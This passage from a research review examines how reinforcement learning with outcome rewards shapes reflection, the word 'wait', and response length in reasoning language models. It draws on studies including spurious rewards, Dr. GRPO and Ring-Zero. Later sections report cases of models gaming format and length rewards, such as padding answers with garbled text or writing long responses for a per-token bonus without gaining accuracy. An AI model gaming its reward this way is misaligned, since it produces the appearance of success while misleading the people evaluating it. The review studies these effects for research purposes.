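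Reinforcement learning changed the rate much less when OLMo-3 was first fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The rate rose from 3.86 to 4.52 in the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 4.52 to 4.23 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

### A judge that reversed the trend

Because a word can spread without any extra checking, Kou and colleagues also tried to count revisions directly, meaning sentences that change or reject something the model has written. They had two language models label sentences from OLMo-3's base and from a late stage of its zero-RL training, and compared the labels with human ones:

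| Labels from | Revisions in the base | Revisions late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |

Revisions became much more common according to the human labels, but half as common according to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the judge the researchers had chosen in advance. The judge's sentence-by-sentence agreement with the human labels was reasonably good, with a kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But its mistakes were uneven, and it labeled far too many sentences in the base model's text as revisions, which was enough to make the rise appear as a fall.

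The human figures are rough because they come from only 60 sentences, and the 95% interval around the 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. The audit still shows that good average agreement doesn't guarantee a correct trend, so Kou and colleagues based their main conclusions on counts of the word. Those counts have the same problem as before, which is that a model can use the word without checking its reasoning.

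Zeng and colleagues' result for Mistral-Small-24B also depends on a model judge, in this case GPT-4o. GPT-4o labeled almost no verification or backtracking in the base model's text, so it can't have hidden a rise through early false positives, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did. It might instead have overcounted these behaviors in the trained model's text. A human audit of that run would be more useful than another count of "wait", because the run is the strongest evidence that reflection appeared during reinforcement learning.

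### What DeepSeek disclosed about its base model

Outsiders can't trace DeepSeek-V3-Base in the same way without its training text and earlier checkpoints. In the supplement to their *Nature* paper, Guo and colleagues write that they did not deliberately add synthetic data, even in the last phase of pretraining. They acknowledge that the base model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because some of the web pages contained many of those models' answers. They also infer from the amount of mathematics and code in the data that the base model had seen many reasoning traces. On their account, this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then identify the good ones and improve on them.

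That description agrees more with DeepSeek's critics than the paper's main claim does, but it doesn't specify how much of the text contained self-correction. Before 2025, OpenAI's models mostly showed users finished answers, so pages copied from them would probably have taught worked solutions more than self-correction. People on internet forums do change their minds halfway through a problem, and the "awkward silence" that Liu and colleagues found in one of the base model's responses sounds more like a forum post than another language model's output.

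Kou and colleagues' results don't settle where "wait" entered DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training either. Their zero-RL runs cover English mathematics and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3-Base is about twenty times that size. A larger model may retain more of the rare patterns in its training text, which would leave more of them for the reward to reinforce. In DeepSeek's account of its own run, "wait" was nearly absent at first and frequent later, which looks more like the exception on Qwen3-4B-Base than like OLMo-3. How close the resemblance is depends on how often DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote the word, which neither Guo and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report.

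## Experiments that change the starting model or the reward

The models that Kou and colleagues compared differ in data, size and training recipe. Other researchers have changed one thing at a time, either the starting model or the reward, and repeated the reinforcement learning to see which habits grew and which disappeared.

### Giving Llama the habits of Qwen

Gandhi and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in March 2025, using the arithmetic game Countdown. Given the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a player could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers trained two base models of the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps each with PPO. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and the right format earned 0.1. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to climb, reaching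 about 60% by the end. Llama finished at about 30%.

GPT-4o-mini counted four behaviours in the responses: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining (working back from the target to the given numbers). Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B did all four more often than Llama-3.2-3B. It also did them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times its size but still rarely backtracked.

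To test whether these behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama to use them before the reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown puzzles in prescribed styles, and fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of them. One set of solutions showed all four behaviours, and the others showed backtracking alone or with one of the other three. After the same reinforcement learning as before, the primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

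Priming also taught Llama to write longer responses, and the extra length alone might have explained its improvement. To test this, the researchers primed some copies with examples that had no reasoning, and others with meaningless filler as long as the solutions that showed all four behaviours. These copies finished at about 30–35%, much like the unprimed Llama. Qwen stopped showing the behaviours it had started with when it was primed with the examples that had no reasoning.

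Llama did just as well when every solution in the priming set ended in a wrong answer. The later reinforcement learning still rewarded only right answers. The wrong solutions may also have contained plenty of good checking, since a Countdown player can do every calculation correctly, reject every failed combination and still fail to reach the target.

In the model primed with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less common. Yet each of the two that declined survived when the researchers had primed the model with only that behaviour and backtracking. Whether a behaviour lasts seems to depend partly on what else the model can do.

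In the priming experiments, every dataset that contained any reasoning included backtracking, so no copy of Llama learned from solutions that go straight to the answer. Some of the benefit could therefore have come from seeing worked Countdown puzzles of any kind.

A further experiment had a better control. Qwen2.5-32B sorted pages from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, by whether they showed the four behaviours, then rewrote each page as a question, a line of thought and an answer. One version of Llama continued its pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of pages with the behaviours, and another on the same amount without them. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the version trained on pages with the behaviours did about as well as Qwen, while the other improved only a little. Both sets contained mathematics in the same format from the same rewriter, so neither the mathematics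 nor the format can explain the difference.

However, Gandhi and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-32B to make sure that the behaviours appeared when it rewrote text for the reflective set. The result therefore shows the effect that a small amount of deliberately reflective text can have, rather than the effect of ordinary web pages. The amount was about a thousandth of the reasoning traces in OLMo-3's mid-training.

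The OctoThinker project also changed a late stage of Llama's training by using high-quality mathematical text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that this made the models substantially better at mathematics both before and after reinforcement learning. This result is further evidence that the starting model matters, but mathematical text can improve many abilities besides reflection. Gandhi and colleagues' comparison is more specific to reflection because their control models were also trained on mathematical text.

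### Traces from a reasoning model

The priming examples came from the same puzzle that the model was later rewarded for solving. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tested whether a similar effect appears in mathematics more broadly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on either long or short solutions to the MATH training problems. The long solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that backtracks and corrects itself, and the short ones came from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning then added more than three points to the MATH-500 scores of models trained on long solutions, and almost nothing to the scores of those trained on short ones. The two teachers differ in more than how often they reflect, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reflection as Gandhi and colleagues' control did.

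Another of their comparisons suggests that simply adding reflection isn't enough. They built long traces piece by piece, prompting one model to break down a problem and solve the parts, and OpenAI's o1-mini to write reflections that corrected mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B did worse after training on these than on about the same number of QwQ's own traces:

| Traces used for fine-tuning | MATH-500 before and after RL | TheoremQA before and after RL | MMLU-Pro before and after RL |
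|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled from separate steps | 48.2% → 52.4% | 21.0% → 21.0% | 18.1% → 19.2% |
| Written by QwQ-32B-Preview | 54.1% → 59.4% | 21.8% → 25.2% | 32.0% → 34.6% |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can't significantly improve the model trained on assembled traces. That is too strong for MATH-500, where that model gained 4.2 points and the other model gained 5.3. The difference is clearer on the other two tests, which are less similar to the training problems. Perhaps a model can learn when to use reflections only if they respond to the reasoning around them.

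Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model that already reflects do so more often. Yeo and colleagues applied it directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and counted how often the model used "wait", "recheck", "alternatively", "retry" and "however". Its MATH-500 score rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but none of these words became noticeably more common, not even "recheck", which the base model already used. Fine-tuning the same base model on QwQ's traces raised its score to 84.0%, and reinforcement learning after that added another 1.9 points.

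Yeo and colleagues also looked for the source of the habit by searching OpenWebMath for phrases typical of an "aha moment". They found many matches in forum threads, where people propose different approaches and correct one another. Gandhi and colleagues had found that backtracking and verification were rare in a sample of 200,000 pages from OpenWebMath and a similar collection. The two findings are compatible, and together they fit a base model trained on some examples of reflection that seldom produces it.

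### A planted word that training removed

To add only the word "wait", Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait,". Afterwards the model wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens, about twice the typical rate for models fine-tuned on reasoning traces. They then trained it for 400 steps with their own GRPO recipe. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word disappeared, with no occurrences in about 3.1 million tokens.

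The response limit might have caused this. Before the reinforcement learning, 48.4% of responses reached the limit of 3,072 tokens and so received no reward. If the responses with the most "wait" were also the longest, GRPO would have made the word less common because those responses reached the limit, even if the word itself did no harm. Responses became much shorter during training, falling from an average of 2,466 tokens to 767.

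Kou and colleagues tested the length explanation in several ways. When they counted only finished responses, the rate still fell from 6.91 to zero, but the limit had been in force throughout training, so this result can't rule out the explanation. They also planted the word with only 64 traces, after which 18.5% of responses reached the limit, and the rate fell from 1.60 per 1,000 tokens to two occurrences in 2.5 million tokens. For the strongest check, they repeated the original experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Among finished responses, the rate fell from 7.45 to less than 0.01, or about 0.03% of its starting value. They had decided in advance that anything below 20% of the starting value would count against the length explanation.

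They also planted "Next," in place of "Wait,". Reinforcement learning removed most of that too, leaving 12%. But in the runs that had started with "Wait,", "Next," became almost five times as common. So training seems to have removed much of the planted style whichever word was used, and to have suppressed "wait" especially strongly.

That doesn't necessarily mean it removed any useful checking, since the planted "Wait," only appeared at the start of sentences in solutions that were already correct. Two runs from the same base model without a planted word reached 74.4% and 74.2%, close to the 77.6% here, so the model could evidently do well without the word.

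Reinforcement learning also doesn't always remove a habit that a model learned by imitation. During reinforcement learning, the frequency of the word "wait" rose from 1.56 to 2.58 per 1,000 tokens in Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models, and from 3.77 to 6.65 in a version of MiMo-7B fine-tuned on traces. Those models had learned from full reasoning traces, and other groups trained them with other recipes.

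### Changing which tokens get the credit

All of these experiments rewarded correct answers. Yeo and colleagues also varied how much of that reward reached the earlier parts of a response, starting from a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on QwQ's traces. PPO can discount the reward so that tokens further from the end receive less of it. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99, a token 500 places before the end receives less than 1% of the reward.

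When the researchers lowered the discount factor for the correctness reward, the model switched approaches more often, dropping any that didn't soon lead to an answer, and its scores fell. They suspect that the early steps of a good solution were no longer getting enough credit. The change made backtracking more frequent but less useful, which would look like progress if measured by counting reflective words.

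### Rewards for wrong answers, and for nothing

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, broke the link between reward and correctness altogether. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only what earned a reward. The base model had scored 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The base model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
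| The correct answer, with a single training question | 26.0 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 points |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding wrong answers can still provide some information, because many wrong answers come from mostly sound reasoning, whereas a random reward provides none. Yet random rewards raised the score even when only one response in a thousand received one, although the score fluctuated for a while first.

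Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65.0% of its responses, even though it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for responses without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score.) Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as high as 95.6%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, that increase would have added about 10 points, nearly half of the gain.

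The researchers then induced the Python habit directly by making the model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. Rewarding boxed answers stopped helping once responses containing Python could no longer earn the reward. Under the same restriction, rewarding wrong answers and rewarding correct ones both still helped on MATH-500, so Python can't be the whole explanation.

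The same habit of writing code was harmful in Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model. It wrote code in 92.2% of its responses, and 39.9% of those were correct, compared with 61.5% of its responses without code. Training made code less common, and the problems on which the model switched from code to plain language accounted for 93.9% of its improvement. This shows that an outcome reward can reduce a very common habit when the alternative works better.

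Llama and OLMo-2 models, by contrast, stayed about where they started or got worse when trained with random or wrong-answer rewards, and OLMo2-7B made significant gains only when correct answers were rewarded. Training on a single question, which Wang and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2025, also often failed outside the Qwen family. One question can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 26-point gain from such training suggests that it was mostly learning to use methods it already had.

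DeepSeek and others have inferred that the reward must have selected reflection for being useful, because reflection became more common as scores rose. A result from Shao and colleagues weakens that inference, although they tracked the use of Python rather than reflection. Python use became more common even under a random reward, which did not favor it.

### Clipping, contamination or a strong model

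On average, a random reward gives every response an advantage of zero, so updates that make a response more likely and updates that make it less likely should cancel out. Shao and colleagues suggested in 2025 that GRPO's clipping prevents this, and they adopted that explanation in a February 2026 revision. They now also write that gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

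With the usual setting, clipping ignores updates that would raise a token's probability once it is more than 20% above its value when the model wrote the response, and updates that would lower it once it is more than 20% below. The remaining updates pull the token back toward that value. But Wu and colleagues point out that a token with a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to be pulled down, which is impossible, so it can only be pulled up. A token with a probability of 0.001 reaches its upper limit at 0.0012. Clipping would therefore strengthen what a model already does most of the time, such as writing Python, and do little for a "wait" that it almost never writes.

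When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though repeated runs varied widely. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found instead that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Clipping could still matter, because under a random reward the larger part is noise that tends to average out over many updates, while even a small bias from clipping adds up.

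Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards merely helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B recall MATH-500 problems it had seen before. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, whose problems are newer than the model, Qwen's figure was zero. Qwen had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems during pretraining, probably with solutions.

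They then trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic, such as long expressions with fractions and squares, which it can't have memorised. Correct rewards improved its results steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. In these runs, the correct reward increased as the answer got closer to the exact decimal, instead of being the usual 1 or 0. Shao and colleagues' own results point the same way. On the 2025 AIME, which is also newer than the model, the rewards other than the correct one changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

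Shao and colleagues report that the model stays accurate when the numbers in a familiar problem change, so recall of stored answers can't explain everything. But it stops writing Python when someone rewrites the story around the numbers. It may have memorised a method for certain kinds of question as well as some of the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, published in January 2026, also favours memorisation as an explanation, and identifies layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall.

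Chen and colleagues object that random rewards also help models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before the run became unstable and its score collapsed. They think strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most responses are already correct. But in their own formula, the average push towards correct responses is zero for any model, strong or weak, so the formula can explain why a strong model's score fluctuates less but not why it rises. They also note signs that the distilled model's base and teacher had both seen MATH-500 problems, so the result isn't a clean test of contamination.

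*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, treats the question as open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping. Whichever explanation is right, the contamination result makes many of the accuracy gains quoted for Qwen models weak evidence that a model has learned to reason better, with or without reflection. Those gains, including the rise from 41.0% to 77.6% in Kou and colleagues' experiment, were measured on MATH-500. The disappearance of "wait" doesn't depend on the test in the same way.

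### Why one planted habit survived and another didn't

In Countdown, reinforcement learning strengthened the backtracking and verification that Gandhi and colleagues had added to the model, but in Kou and colleagues' experiment it eliminated the added word "wait". Both results make sense if training with an outcome reward preserves a habit only when it helps more than the alternatives. Checks are especially useful in Countdown, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could learn to solve about three-quarters of the MATH-500 problems without "wait", and adding the word may not have made the model check its work.

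The two experiments differ in the task, the model, the algorithm and what the researchers planted, so the reason for the contrast is still a guess. Setlur and colleagues' work on multiplication offers that guess some support, because planting real checks in a Llama model led to continued gains from reinforcement learning. A direct test would be to plant real checks in one copy of a model and a "wait" with no check after it in another, at the same rate, and train both on the same problems.

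Gandhi and colleagues' experiments are still the best evidence that a model's starting habits affect what reinforcement learning can achieve. They both strengthened and weakened those habits, and Llama's results and Qwen's behaviour changed accordingly. But none of the models to which researchers added habits had more than 8 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3-Base is over 80 times that size. The Llama result also doesn't show that habits have to be added before reinforcement learning. With only 250 training steps and four responses per puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B had far less chance than DeepSeek-R1-Zero to develop a rare habit during reinforcement learning.

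## Longer answers and format tricks that look like reflection

DeepSeek took the increasing length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Longer responses can contain more checking, but also more repetition or nonsense. In February 2025, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 8,000 MATH questions and tracked length and reflection separately. Responses got shorter for roughly the first 1,700 gradient steps and then longer, but the total number of reflective phrases didn't follow the same pattern. Something other than reflection must have been changing the length, possibly the arithmetic of the training algorithm.

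### Dividing by length

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, it then averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, each token in response i has the weight

weight per token = Aᵢ / |oᵢ|

where Aᵢ is the response's advantage and |oᵢ| is its length in tokens. In their March 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues argued that this division biases the training.

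Suppose the model gives two right answers and two wrong ones to a question, and each pair has one response of 100 tokens and one of 400. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. The table shows the weights with and without the division by length. Without it, the algorithm just adds up the tokens.

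| Response | Divided: each token | Divided: whole response | Summed: each token | Summed: whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +1 | +1 | +100 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +0.0025 | +1 | +1 | +400 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −1 | −1 | −100 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.0025 | −1 | −1 | −400 |

A model that has gone wrong by the hundredth token can stop there or write 300 more tokens and still be wrong. With division by answer length, training discourages each token of the longer answer only a quarter as strongly as each token of the shorter one. The update therefore lowers the probability of stopping more than that of continuing, so wrong answers get longer. For right answers the effect is reversed, and training favours short ones.

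This doesn't necessarily make responses longer on average. In the example, the short responses have weights of +0.01 and −0.01, which cancel, and so do the weights of the long ones. If a model's response length were fixed before it started writing, the updates would have no net effect on length. The bias arises only if what the model has written so far is related to whether it will succeed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same tendency, with low accuracy leading to longer responses and high accuracy to shorter ones, but argues that it matters little in GRPO because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. It describes a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that applies clipping to whole responses.

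The bias favours any text that prolongs a failing attempt, whether the model writes "Let me check that again" or repeats its last line. If a model already tends to write "wait" when it is stuck, the bias could make the word more common without making its checks more useful.

### What the correction changed

Liu and colleagues' correction is called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the response's length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, a step that had given extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. In the example, the advantages become +0.5 and −0.5. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, every token has a weight of +0.0005 or −0.0005, however long its response is.

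To measure the effect, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with each algorithm, rewarding only correct answers. Under both, responses initially grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had started to level off, while Dr. GRPO largely prevented this further growth. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter and left accuracy about the same. In a Llama-3.2-3B model with extra mathematical pretraining, accuracy and length rose together under GRPO, as in DeepSeek's run, but Dr. GRPO prevented much of the extra length.

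The experiment changed both divisions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. The correction also makes the updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

Replications that used PPO instead of GRPO may have had the same problem. The standard PPO formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in the code of all five open-source projects they examined, including Open-Reasoner-Zero. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length, so the division is harmless. Yet Kou and colleagues found almost no "wait" in the output of Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, so a biased loss alone evidently doesn't make a model write "wait" often.

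### Did the bias affect DeepSeek-R1-Zero?

The formula that Liu and colleagues criticise comes from *DeepSeekMath*. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* and its supplement instead write the objective using the probability of each whole output, without dividing by length. Taken literally, this gives a longer response more total weight, like the summed columns in the table, but it could also be shorthand for the older token-by-token formula. Only the training code would show which version DeepSeek ran, so we can't assume that the length bias affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

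Liu and colleagues found that the model's wrong answers were about eight times as long as DeepSeek-V3-Base's (8,206 characters on average, compared with 1,039), and its right answers had grown by about the same factor. This is some indirect evidence that the division did not cause most of the growth, because the division pushes right answers to be shorter, so wrong answers should have grown much more. The comparison is rough because it leaves out responses that hit the length limit, many of which may have been wrong. The researchers also think wrong answers are longer partly because they come from harder questions.

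DeepSeek acknowledges that the algorithm can affect response length. In PPO, the KL penalty accumulates token by token as part of the reward, so longer responses tend to receive a larger total penalty. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this may keep responses from growing. GRPO doesn't apply the penalty this way.

### The opposite result in Ring-Zero

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang and colleagues attribute the growth in length to the other method, which sums the loss over all tokens without dividing by length. They used it in the first stage of training because their base models wrote short responses and they wanted longer ones. In the second stage they divided by length to stop the growth. In a separate comparison on the 104-billion-parameter model, summing also made responses much longer, while averaging within each response kept their length flat.

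This is almost the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. Dr. GRPO and Ring-Zero's first stage both weight every token equally, regardless of response length. Liu and colleagues adopted this method to restrain length, while the Ring-Zero team used it to increase length, and both report that it worked.

Both groups agree that dividing by length weakens each token in a long response, and that changing the loss can change response length even when the reward stays the same. They disagree because they look at different parts of the table. Liu and colleagues compare single tokens, and point out that the division reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. Tang and colleagues compare whole responses, and point out that without the division a long right answer counts for 400 and a short one for 100. Their argument leaves out the bottom row, where a long wrong answer also counts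 for 400, against length. Summing therefore doesn't favour long responses unless they are right more often than short ones.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Balanced Aggregation* that when every token has equal weight, the total influence of the right answers is proportional to their average length, and the same holds for the wrong answers. If right answers averaged 400 tokens and wrong ones 100, the right answers would have four times the influence of an equal number of wrong ones. Averaging within each response removes this imbalance but gives the tokens in long responses less weight.

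In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrong answers were systematically longer than right ones, so equal token weights gave the wrong answers too much influence. That should discourage long answers, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Ring-Zero's base model rarely wrote out its working, so right answers may have been longer than wrong ones early in training, and summing would then encourage long answers. This would explain why the two results differ, but it is a guess until someone compares the lengths of right and wrong answers early in Ring-Zero's training. The runs also differed in other ways, including model size, clipping and response limits.

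Dividing by length can lengthen responses in some tasks but shorten them in others. In computer vision, *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to list the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have a positive advantage. Dividing by length reinforced them further and pushed the model towards reporting fewer objects, so the researchers switched to Dr. GRPO's constant.

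### Length inertia

Tang and colleagues also tracked the length of the model's responses to simple questions that it got right on the first attempt. These responses kept getting longer throughout training. The researchers call this "length inertia" and think the model has learned that writing more is a safer way to collect reward.

A correct response earns the same reward at any length. If all sixteen responses to an easy question are correct and properly formatted, the question provides no training signal, so the model can't learn from it to write more. The extra length probably spreads from harder questions, where training has changed how the model writes in general. That makes length inertia a side effect of training rather than gaming, which would mean earning reward without producing the result the researchers wanted. Some of the growth might also come from the choice of questions. If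 the set of questions solved on the first attempt expanded as the model improved, it would have come to include harder ones that need longer answers.

A second experiment avoids that problem. When Tang and colleagues trained the 104-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 32,000 tokens instead of 16,000, its average response was nearly twice as long but its reward was only slightly higher. DeepSeek also doubled its limit partway through training, and both accuracy and response length jumped. A higher limit can evidently help much more at one stage of training than at another.

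The finished trillion-parameter model shows how quickly the benefit can shrink. Its third stage of training gave it three token budgets:

| Budget | Average tokens used | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| Long | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

On the AIME, going from short to medium answers added 22 points, while going from medium to long, a much larger increase in length, added 0.6. On the HMMT, a harder mathematics competition, the last step still added about four points. A model that writes 20,000 tokens on every problem therefore gains little from most of them, although the extra length does help on the hardest problems.

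### Longer responses without any success

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model without any correct answers. They used PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve in extensive sampling, so every response earned the same reward of −0.5. Responses still got longer, even though no correct answer had rewarded the model for checking its work.

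Their explanation depends on how PPO assigns credit. PPO compares the actual reward with the last prediction from its second network, and passes the difference back through the response. With the usual setting of λ = 0.95, the difference shrinks by 5% with each token, so almost all of it falls on the last few dozen tokens. Its total is about 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, times the original difference, whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. The software then divides by the length, T:

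average loss ≈ −20R / T

Here R is the difference between the reward and the prediction. If R is −0.5, the loss is 0.1 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.025 for one of 400. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so it favours longer responses when they fail. When R is positive, the loss is negative and training favours shorter responses. The derivation assumes that the network's predictions change little from one token to the next.

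Fatemi and colleagues also plot length against loss and treat the strong correlation as direct evidence for this explanation. The correlation is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the loss formula divides by length, so longer failures would have a smaller loss even if something else had made them longer. The growth in length is more informative, but the model had already learned to write long traces, and they measured length rather than reflection.

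The result also doesn't carry over directly to GRPO. When every response to a question fails, GRPO's advantages are all zero and only the KL penalty remains. On four olympiad problems of this kind, the same distilled model soon wrote fewer than 80 tokens. If DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write more by this route, it must therefore have learned from questions with a mixture of right and wrong answers rather than from those on which all sixteen responses failed.

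Fatemi and colleagues prove that if a response has a negative advantage, making its final end-of-text token less likely reduces the loss, which encourages the model to keep writing. Making any other token in the response less likely also reduces the loss, so the theorem alone doesn't establish how lengths will change overall. They reject Liu and colleagues' derivation because a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the number that divides it. This is true of the whole response, which has a total weight of 1 at either length in the example. But it doesn't refute Liu and colleagues' argument, because the choice between stopping and continuing happens at a single token, whose weight falls from 0.01 to 0.0025 in the longer response.

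Fatemi and colleagues distinguish this kind of growth from reward hacking, or gaming, because the model hasn't found a loophole in the reward. In their account, responses get longer first, and any benefit comes later, when a longer response sometimes reaches the right answer and training reinforces whatever it contains.

If so, further training should be able to remove much of the length. The researchers gave two distilled models a second round of PPO on just eight MATH problems, which the models could solve at least some of the time. On MATH-500, the smaller model's average response fell from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. The larger model's average response fell from 3,718 to 2,041 tokens, and its accuracy from 92.9% to 90.3%. The researchers describe accuracy as stable or better, but it fell slightly for both models on all three mathematics tests. The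 average rose only because of large gains on a multiple-choice science test. These results suggest that most of the removed text was unnecessary, though some of it may have helped the models answer correctly.

### What the format reward teaches

Format rewards can also change response length. In their February study, Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a number puzzle. A response earned 0 if the scoring program couldn't read its answer, 0.1 if the answer was in the right format but wrong, and 1 if it was correct. Responses first became shorter and then suddenly much longer, as in several replications of DeepSeek's work, a pattern other researchers had taken for an "aha moment".

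Liu and colleagues separated the responses by reward and found two phases. Until step 88, the model mainly learned to get the 0.1 reward by finishing within the token limit and putting its answer between the right tags. Long wrong answers became rarer, so the average length dropped. After step 88, the model began to get the full reward more often by trying more combinations of numbers, and its correct responses became longer. It also wrote more superficial reflections, which added to the surge in length.

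A reward of 0.1 can dominate early training because of how GRPO scales rewards. If one of sixteen responses earns 0.1 and the others earn nothing, the mean is 0.00625 and the standard deviation is about 0.024. The advantage is therefore +3.87, the same as for a single correct answer in a group of failures. If instead one response is correct, eight are wrong but readable, and seven are unreadable, the correct one gets about +3.79, the readable wrong ones −0.05 and the unreadable ones −0.48. GRPO can therefore stop reinforcing readable wrong answers once correct ones start to appear.

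Answers got shorter early on because the model learned to write the readable answers the researchers wanted, so the drop isn't gaming. A length curve that dips and then climbs can therefore come from two ordinary kinds of learning, one about format and one about the puzzle. In Zhou and colleagues' visual model, the dip came because the model stopped writing HTML code.

The prompt template can also make reinforcement learning look more powerful than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics tests when Liu and colleagues gave it the bare questions, but only 7.9% with DeepSeek's template. With a suitable set of training questions, reinforcement learning brought the model to about 40% from either start, a gain of about 32 points from the lower score and 7 from the higher. Most of the larger gain came from recovering from an unfamiliar format. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba,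 reports a similar problem in its own zero-RL run when the prompt asked for answers in a format other than the box its base model normally used.

### When the rule leaves a gap

Ring-Zero tested two format rules on the 104-billion-parameter model. The loose rule required only a pair of tags around the reasoning. Under this rule, responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. Tang and colleagues read the responses and found that the model was giving an answer and then adding endless garbled text. The strict rule also required tags around the answer and an end-of-text marker straight after them, which stopped the growth.

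Tang and colleagues say that the model exploited the loose rule. It did game the format reward in the sense that it satisfied the rule without producing the clean response they wanted. But the garbled text earned nothing extra, since a response that stopped after its answer would have received the same reward. A side effect of the loss better explains the length. Every token in a rewarded response gets a positive advantage, including the ones after the answer, and the loose rule didn't penalize the extra text. A chart of response length would have shown steady growth here too, although the extra text contained no reasoning.

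Rewarding length directly produced a clearer case of gaming. Zhou and colleagues' instruction-tuned visual model had stopped writing out much reasoning, so they added 0.001 to its reward for every token, hoping it would think more carefully. A thousand extra tokens added as much reward as a correct answer. Responses became much longer, but accuracy hardly changed.

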